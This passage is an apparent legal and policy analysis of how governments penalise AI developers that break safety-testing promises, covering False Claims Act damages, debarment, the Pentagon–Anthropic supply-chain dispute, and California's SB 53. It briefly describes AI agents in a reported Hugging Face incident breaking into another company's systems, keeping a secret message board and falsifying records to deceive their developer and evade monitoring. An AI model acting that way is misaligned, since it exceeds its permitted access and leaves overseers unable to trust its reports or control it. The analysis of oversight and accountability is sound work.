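LOGZONE, a much smaller Navy contractor, paid $507,144 in a case that the government started without a whistleblower. The company had assessed its own security, and the National Law Review says this system of self-assessment depends "almost entirely on the honesty of those completing it".

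The analogy is limited because Illumina and the defence contractors were measured against written standards, and no comparable standard exists for an escape test. The companies also settled, so no court decided whether the falsehoods were material or how much they had cost the government.

Cases about ordinary product testing help with the first problem, because they depend on what the contract required. Insect Shield, which treated Army uniforms with insecticide, agreed in February 2026 to pay $1.4 million over claims that it had not met its contracts' quality-testing requirements for six years, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Military Uniform Manufacturer Pays $1.4M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. In August, Tetra Tech agreed to pay $57 million over government allegations that its subsidiary had faked soil samples in a radiation clean-up at a former naval shipyard in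 San Francisco, according to the GRC Report. The soil tests were a large part of what the Navy was buying, so their importance was obvious. An AI developer's tests, however, usually come with a working product, and Veldane will point out that federal staff used its chatbot happily for months.

### Whistleblowers, and the government's power to stop them

A private person can sue under the Act on the government's behalf. The whistleblower normally receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case and 25–30% if it doesn't. ILC's former director of cybersecurity will get $2.35 million, or 18%, and a former Illumina manager got $1.9 million, or 19%. Such awards give an engineer like the one at Veldane a strong incentive to come forward.

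The government can also end such a suit over the whistleblower's objection. The Fifth Circuit's *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (2026), decided on November 13, comes closest so far to a case about falsified safety tests on a product the government badly wanted. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, which ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Jackson alleged that Pfizer had given regulators fabricated or manipulated data, and that without that data they would not have authorised the vaccine, which the government then bought.

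The Justice Department at first let Jackson proceed alone, but later stepped in to have the case dismissed. It argued that the claims lacked merit, contradicted public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with document demands. The court upheld the dismissal without a trial of the allegations. An administration that had built its AI strategy around Veldane's model could make the same arguments. The department has already encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more whistleblower suits, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026).

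Ventavia fired Jackson on the day Jackson contacted the Food and Drug Administration, but Jackson's retaliation claim also failed. The trial court found that Jackson hadn't adequately alleged any activity the Act protects, or that Ventavia knew of it. An engineer at Veldane would be safer complaining in writing that the company is billing the government based on a false statement than complaining only that the science is poor.

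Whistleblower suits also face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, ruled in the *Zafirov* case that a whistleblower who sues for the United States acts as a federal officer and so must be properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit vacated that decision on September 1, 2026, because a whistleblower's role lasts for only one case and doesn't pass to a successor. Arnold & Porter's *A Continuing Question* (2026) stresses that the appeals court's ruling was narrow. The court sent two other arguments back to the district court, that whistleblowers aren't accountable to the president and that only the executive branch may enforce the government's claims.

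Further challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits when Dinsmore published *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett have shown interest in the question, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). For now, qui tam suits can go ahead. If the Supreme Court struck down the provisions, the Justice Department could still bring cases itself, as it did against LOGZONE, but it would lose its best source of information about what happens inside a laboratory.

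### What Veldane would owe

A company that violates the False Claims Act owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* lists the penalty as between $14,308 and $28,619. These 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown left officials without the inflation figure needed to update them, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

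Veldane sent ten invoices before the termination and received $12.5 million. Ten penalties come to between $143,080 and $286,190, so the total would depend mostly on how a court measures the loss. The two sides would disagree over that measure much as they would over a price reduction. The table compares losses based on the whole price, an assumed 20% difference in value between a tested and an untested model, and $300,000 for the missing test.

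| Measure of the loss | Loss | Three times the loss | Total with ten penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole price paid | $12.5 million | $37.5 million | $37.6–37.8 million |
| 20% of the price | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $7.6–7.8 million |
| Cost of the skipped test | $300,000 | $900,000 | $1.0–1.2 million |

The top figure is hard to defend when the agency got ten months of useful work from the chatbot. Veldane could reduce the multiple to two if it cooperated fully and reported the fraud within 30 days of learning of it, before any case had begun and before it knew of any investigation. Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, received credit for cooperating after it disclosed its own cybersecurity violations. The company and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

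If Veldane had sold the agency a year's access for one dollar, as some developers have done, three times the loss would be $3. With one invoice and one penalty, the total would be between $14,311 and $28,622, and a whistleblower could expect at most about $8,600 plus legal fees. Courts have generally refused to count wider losses, such as the cost of cleaning up after an escaped agent. If forty agencies each paid a dollar on separate invoices, the total would be between $572,440 and $1,144,880. If GSA paid a single $40 invoice for all of them, the total would be less than $29,000. A free trial might produce no claim for payment, and then the Act wouldn't apply.

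### Suspension and debarment in the United States

A developer that sells to the government for a dollar presumably hopes for larger contracts later, so losing access to those contracts would hurt it more than the fine. Each federal agency has a suspending and debarring official, separate from the contracting officer, who can exclude a company from new contracts across the executive branch.

Suspension is a temporary measure that the official can impose quickly. It requires a reason to act immediately and "adequate evidence" of misconduct, which is a low standard. The engineers' messages about the cancelled test could well be enough. A suspension normally lasts up to twelve months while an investigation continues, with a possible six-month extension, but it can last longer if legal proceedings have started.

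To debar a company, the official needs a conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence. The causes include fraud in obtaining a contract, deliberate or repeated failure to perform, and anything else serious enough to cast doubt on the company's "present responsibility". Another cause is that the company's leaders have credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation on a federal contract and knowingly fail to report it. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years. The company has 30 days to respond after it receives notice, and it is ineligible for new contracts during that time.

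Officials may exclude a company only to protect the government, not to punish it. They can therefore act before a trial and on weaker evidence than a criminal court would need, but they must also consider whether the company can be trusted now. If Veldane has dismissed the manager, run the test and put someone independent in charge of test records, the official may decide that debarment is unnecessary, however bad the original lie was. If an official debarred Veldane simply to frighten other developers, a court could overturn the decision.

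Many suspension and debarment cases end in an agreement under which the company accepts monitoring and stays eligible for contracts. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, and lifted the suspension in March 2014 in return for five years of commitments on safety and ethics. Existing contracts usually continue during a suspension or debarment, and an agency head can make exceptions to the exclusion for compelling reasons. Settling a False Claims Act case doesn't automatically protect a company from debarment, because the Justice Department's settlements normally leave that option open.

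### Exclusion under the UK Procurement Act 2023

The British system, in force since February 2025, gives more of the decision to individual buyers. A public body must exclude a supplier if a mandatory ground applies, such as a conviction for fraud or bribery, and may exclude it on a discretionary ground. In both cases, the buyer must also judge that the problem is continuing or likely to recur, which resembles the American test of present responsibility.

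Two of the discretionary grounds would fit Veldane's case. One covers suppliers that gain an unfair advantage in a procurement by improper conduct, including giving misleading information. The buyer doesn't need a conviction, or proof that the falsehood cost it money, so selling at a token price would give a developer no special protection. The other covers serious breach of an earlier public contract. A breach counts as serious if it led to termination, damages or a settlement, so a settlement like the one Veldane offered, $4 million to relabel its termination, could itself support exclusion.

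A minister can also put a supplier on a central debarment list after an investigation. Buyers must then exclude the supplier if the ground for listing is mandatory, and may exclude it if the ground is discretionary. The entry has an end date, generally within five years of the events that led to it, and the supplier can apply for removal or appeal to a court.

The first prominent attempt to use the list followed the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. A public inquiry found that manufacturers of cladding and insulation had misled buyers about how their products performed in fire tests. In February 2025 the government announced debarment investigations into seven organisations connected with the fire, but it paused them later that year to avoid prejudicing the criminal investigation.

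## When the government depends on the vendor or objects to its safeguards

A public body that excludes a supplier has to get the work done some other way, and Britain's experience with Fujitsu shows how hard that can be. Fujitsu supplied the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, which reported shortfalls that didn't exist. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, many of them on evidence from Horizon. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system could cause such shortfalls.

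Public bodies kept hiring Fujitsu. Parliament's Treasury Committee found in 2024 that organisations linked to the Treasury had awarded the company about £1.4 billion of contracts since that judgment. In January 2024, Fujitsu promised not to bid for new government work until a public inquiry finished, except with existing customers. The Post Office, an existing customer, extended the Horizon contract because its replacement system was late.

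Few agencies will ever have better evidence against a supplier than a High Court judgment. Contract enforcement works best when the buyer can do without the vendor and wants more safety than the vendor provides. The US government doesn't always meet these two conditions when it buys AI.

### Switching costs and the short list of suppliers

A buyer is locked in when leaving a vendor would be worse than putting up with the problem. With an AI model, the difficulty of leaving depends on how deeply staff have built the model into their work. Replacing a chatbot may take little more than a new login, but an agency replacing an agent that reads case files and updates a benefits database has to rewrite the agent's instructions and connections, test the new model on old cases and get new security approval.

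In February 2026, the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model Claude, and their timelines for doing so varied widely. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit that followed, describes their responses. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the week. A company that used Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to stop using it.

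Security approval can delay a switch to another vendor. Anthropic's vetting for clearance to support classified work took 18 months. There are also few suppliers. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements went to four developers, and only three of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index earned a C or better. An agency that insisted on good safety testing might have no other supplier after rejecting two of them.

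An agency can prepare by keeping a second model in use. Suppose Veldane's customer had sent a tenth of its work to the rival that charges $1.5 million a month. The backup would have cost $150,000 a month, adding $3.6 million over two years to a $30 million contract. That is a high price for a backup, but it would have let the contracting officer suspend Veldane's agents without stopping the work.

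### Near-free deals and the government's share of revenue

In August and September 2025 GSA announced deals under OneGov, its programme for negotiating prices for the whole government. They included the $1 offers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google charged 47 cents for access through 2026, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months.

An agency that has paid a dollar has almost nothing to withhold, and GSA's cap would limit a claim for decommissioning costs to 25 cents. The agency could still seek reprocurement costs, but while it waited for a ruling, it would be paying the market price to replace a nearly free product.

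Even at full price, government contracts are small beside a leading developer's other sales. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was capped at $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the agreement could have supplied at most about 0.7% of it. OpenAI had a similar agreement and reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so its share would have been below 0.5%. These estimates leave out sales to civilian agencies and sales through contractors, but both companies have grown quickly since, which makes the same agreements an even smaller share of their revenue.

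A ban that reaches a developer's other customers is far more threatening. Anthropic told the California court that losing its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year. Anthropic had an obvious reason to give a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence against it.

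### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, made that wider threat in 2026 against Anthropic, whose safeguards it considered too strict. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system finds and attacks a target without a human decision. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

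In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked for a term allowing "all lawful uses", much like the "any lawful Government purpose" wording that GSA later put in its March draft. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these came from the company's knowledge of how its models behaved. From its training and testing, Anthropic didn't think Claude could reliably run autonomous weapons, and it feared that surveillance with Claude could collect more about Americans than the user intended.

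Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it considers essential. Hegseth probably would not have needed this second threat if his department could easily do without Claude.

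Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon the president told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, gave agencies that relied on them six months to stop, and threatened the company with criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

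The formal designations were dated March 3. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon relied on two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might sabotage the system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and the wider bans | April 8: declined to suspend the exclusion |
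| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

### Each side's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military can't make plans that depend on a supplier that may refuse. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the judge in the California case gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over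 lawful military uses.

The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its views. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon gave it a contract anyway and acted only when the negotiations broke down.

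In California, Judge Rita Lin heard many of the same facts and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin thought many other defence software vendors posed the same risk.

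The memorandum also said the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

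Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ. Section 3252 requires a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority thought a vendor that builds in refusals could do that. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court took key meanings from a dictionary and neglected what Congress had said about the threats it meant to address. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, also concluded that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion.

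The wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about motive. The contract dispute is a good explanation for the Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. It is a much weaker explanation for Hegseth's order that contractors cut off all dealings with Anthropic, including non-military work. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to order that. Its lawyers had earlier told Lin that the Section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude outside Pentagon work, according to a Wiley alert, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

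On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under Section 4713. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban.

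The Pentagon never complained during these events that Anthropic had tested too little. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and did not say the model was unsafe. A customer that objects to a developer's safeguards has no interest in enforcing a promise of more, and a developer with weak testing but permissive terms could suit it better.

### Grok

The government's dealings with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggest that this can happen. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4, but did not publish its system card until August. The Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI less than a week after the release.

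WIRED reported that GSA had dropped a planned deal with xAI after the antisemitic posts, and that an official later told staff the White House wanted Grok back on the list. GSA announced its 42-cent deal in September. A coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen had asked the Office of Management and Budget to bar Grok, arguing that it failed the administration's own requirement for truthful and neutral AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon about its agreement with xAI the same month. She wrote again in March 2026, after the Pentagon approved Grok for classified systems, and asked what evidence xAI had supplied about its safety controls and whether anyone had evaluated it.

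The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that staff at several agencies had also raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability. Public statements from GSA and the Pentagon were about access. GSA presented its deal as a way to give agencies advanced AI cheaply. Hegseth announced in January that Grok would join GenAI.mil, and a Pentagon spokesman later said the department looked forward to deploying it there soon. No agency appears to have published test results that would answer Warren's questions.

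This comparison is limited because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's control over military uses, while xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard. Officials could therefore treat the two companies differently without being inconsistent about testing. They may also have tested Grok in secret. But Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and xAI received an F, and there is no public sign that such differences had much influence on officials' decisions.

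### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

The government can also put pressure on a developer without using a contract. On June 2, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, which tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model meets the threshold and, if it does, can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Section 3(c) says the order doesn't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

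Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. American export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreign users can cause Americans to lose access too.

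The models returned on July 1, after 19 days. Before then, OpenAI had agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said it didn't think this process should become "the long-term default", but called it the best way to work towards wider access.

A Lawfare analysis in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that these events amount to licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. Companies have no legal duty to apply for approval, but declining a voluntary review is risky because they have seen what can happen to a model that officials dislike. The administration finished its framework for the reviews in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American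 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Officials need a way to act quickly. If a model can break into hospital networks, waiting for a new statute would be reckless. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Taking a leading product off the market for 19 days is a far heavier sanction than anything in GSA's clause, but other developers can learn little about safety from it because outsiders don't know what test result would have kept the models on sale. The James Madison Institute warns that a government with this much control over a company's revenue could demand concessions unrelated to safety.

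### How to tell safety enforcement from retaliation

A company accused of weak testing will often say that officials are punishing it for something else, and sometimes it will be right. Its claim is easier to judge if the government published its standard beforehand. Veldane's contract did this by including the company's own statement about its tests. But the June order's benchmark is classified and the framework for using it is unpublished, so a developer can't check whether officials applied the same threshold to its rivals.

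Officials should also give their reasons when they act, and stick to them. Lin treated it as evidence of pretext that the government changed its argument from a claim about shutting Claude off during an operation to one about tampering with later versions. Ordinary contract law is more lenient, because the *Eagle Peak* rule lets the government justify a termination with grounds it finds afterward. That also makes it easier to hide the real reasons for a decision.

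Advance notice gives a company a chance to correct mistakes before they do damage. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, as a military company. As Lin reads that decision, the government must normally show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before labelling it a security risk, unless the matter is urgent. Anthropic received the Section 4713 determination on March 19, more than two weeks after it was dated. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. If an agency suspects that a vendor skipped a test, it could reasonably suspend the model before hearing from the vendor, because it can reverse a suspension within days and needn't announce it to the vendor's other customers.

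The company also needs a court that can examine the decision. Veldane can take its termination to a board of contract appeals, and a company excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Export controls, the government's most powerful tool in 2026, were among the hardest to challenge because Congress exempted most decisions under them from the usual judicial review of agency action, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

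The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the Constitution limits the government's power to end a contract because of what the contractor has said on public matters. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

Even an agency that met all these conditions could choose to enforce a good rule only against companies it disliked. Suppose Veldane and a rival both skipped their escape tests, and officials terminated only Veldane's contract, shortly after its chief executive criticised the president. Veldane did break its promise, so it would probably lose before the board. To win a retaliation claim, it would need to show that its rival had also skipped its tests and kept its contract. That evidence would be in the agency's files, and Veldane might never see it unless agencies had to publish the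 cases in which they found a missing test and decided not to act.

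## Statutory penalties for frontier developers in California, New York and the European Union

Lawmakers who set a penalty by statute have to publish the rule first, so officials can choose whom to pursue but can't invent the standard afterwards. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that sets penalties for developers of frontier models. The two American laws mostly hold developers to their own promises, while the European law also requires them to test their models.

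### The three laws side by side

Under all three laws, whether a model is regulated depends on the computing power used to train it, measured in operations, or individual calculations. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California and New York and 10^25, a tenth as many, in the EU.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it, and the rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

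| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be penalised | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year | The same compute and revenue lines | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; the safety duties cover models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
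| Violations | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own framework | Closely follows California's list | Failing to evaluate models, reduce serious risks or report incidents; refusing information or access; misleading answers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
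| Who enforces | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | European Commission, by its own decision |
| Main defences | The statement was honest and reasonable; the model is below the threshold | Much the same | No intent or negligence; the research exemption |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |

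### The four violations under SB 53

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties for four kinds of violation. It applies only to large frontier developers.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document. The developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information can serve as the report. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious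 crime, or escape from human control.

A developer does not have to publish a report on models it uses only internally. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that made no assessment might argue that it had nothing to summarise, and Veldane could have given a similar answer to a request for documents under the GSA clause.

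The second trigger is a materially false or misleading statement by a developer about catastrophic risk from its models or about whether it follows its framework. This rule applies even if California hasn't bought the model or lost any money, so it can apply to developers that the False Claims Act can't reach. The third trigger is failing to report a critical safety incident on time.

The last trigger applies when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Veldane promised in its framework to run an escape test before every release, so skipping the test is a violation. If a rival's framework said only that staff "consider escape risks where appropriate", the rival could skip the test too, and the Attorney General would struggle to show a violation. A framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the risk of a model getting around oversight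 during internal use, but the law sets no minimum standard for that approach. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

A developer can also lower its own standard. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Veldane could therefore have dropped the escape test, released the model the next day and told the public a month later. It would still have needed a record showing that it changed the policy before it skipped the test.

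The law does not define "per violation". Skipping a test and making a false statement about it are probably two violations. It is less clear whether a false statement that stays online for a year is one violation or many, and the answer could affect the total penalty more than the $1 million cap does.

### How the bill became weaker

In September 2025, two days before the legislative session was due to end, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the changes legislators had made to the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. They had also dropped independent audits, which were due to begin in 2030, and made risk assessments of internal models confidential.

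The good-faith exception covers the ban on false statements, and nothing in the text extends it to the other three triggers for a penalty. A developer that honestly misread its own framework might avoid a penalty for saying it had complied but still owe one for failing to comply. The Attorney General could seek a smaller penalty in such a case, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

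Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier version that included any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". That would probably have covered agents breaking into another company's systems, as in the later attack on Hugging Face. Under the final law, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic level.

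OpenAI's agents injured nobody, but the attack could still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' secret message board and falsified records fit that description reasonably well. But this part excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is such an evaluation. The better reading is that the exclusion doesn't apply, because a hacking test is designed to find out whether a model can exploit a software flaw, not whether it will deceive its developer.

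The public may learn little even when a developer reports an incident, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the compute threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. This is a serious problem for the 10^26 threshold because models that advance the frontier can fall below it.

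The computing power counted under SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. That doesn't bring the smaller Claude models back within the law, because Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from its co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

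The statutory count may also miss some of the computing used to develop a model. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and on distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, and that regulators often leave this computing out. SB 53 mentions neither. If a developer used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model it never released, then used that model's outputs to train a product with 5 × 10^25, the product would probably fall below the law's threshold.

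Anthropic probably remains covered. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold, so one such model is enough, and the law has no procedure for losing that status. Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's models, but not all, so the others could be larger. A commenter on backslashN's post thought the statement was consistent with the Mythos and Fable models being above the threshold.

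SB 53's main duties apply to frontier models, so a covered developer can have other models that fall outside them. The developer must cover its frontier models in its framework, publish a transparency report when it deploys one, and report incidents that involve one. If Anthropic released a very capable Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 wouldn't require a report on it. An attorney general might still act if the company lied about following its framework, or if it had extended the framework to its smaller models and then broke it, but the second ground for action is untested.

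The Attorney General also has to prove how much computing the developer used to train the model. Developers usually keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated it for Claude, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Attorney General could settle the matter with a subpoena, but an outside group deciding whether to file a complaint can't issue one.

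凤凰网 also reports that McCandlish said reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other companies' training figures, so the remark doesn't prove that OpenAI's models were below the threshold.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, which it expects would cover more of its own models than of most rivals'. The improvement might not last long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold in about 15 months, so by early 2028 a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below the new threshold.

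A lower compute threshold also catches more models that pose little risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Many of those would be well behind the frontier by then. California's revenue test would spare small companies, but large ones would have to write reports on models that are no longer a concern.

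It would make more sense to apply the duties to every capable model from a qualifying company, using a capability test as well as the compute count. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can check who is covered. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition by regulation, but under the final law the legislature must pass another bill to change it.

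### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* stated that OpenAI was treating the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

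OpenAI's framework attaches safeguards to that level, some of them meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI may have broken its own framework and made a false statement by claiming to have followed it.

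OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. It based that conclusion on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify the intended meaning.

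The Midas Project answered that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. Encode sponsored SB 53, so it has an interest in seeing the law used, but anyone can check his reading against the published framework.

A court would have to decide who benefits from an unclear promise. Judges usually read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it and an ambiguous penal law in favour of the accused, but here OpenAI would be both the author and the accused. Giving it the benefit of the doubt would give every developer a reason to write vaguely, but refusing could penalise a company for breaking a rule it sincerely understood differently. The fairest evidence would be how OpenAI's staff read the passage before the release, which only the company's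 records could show.

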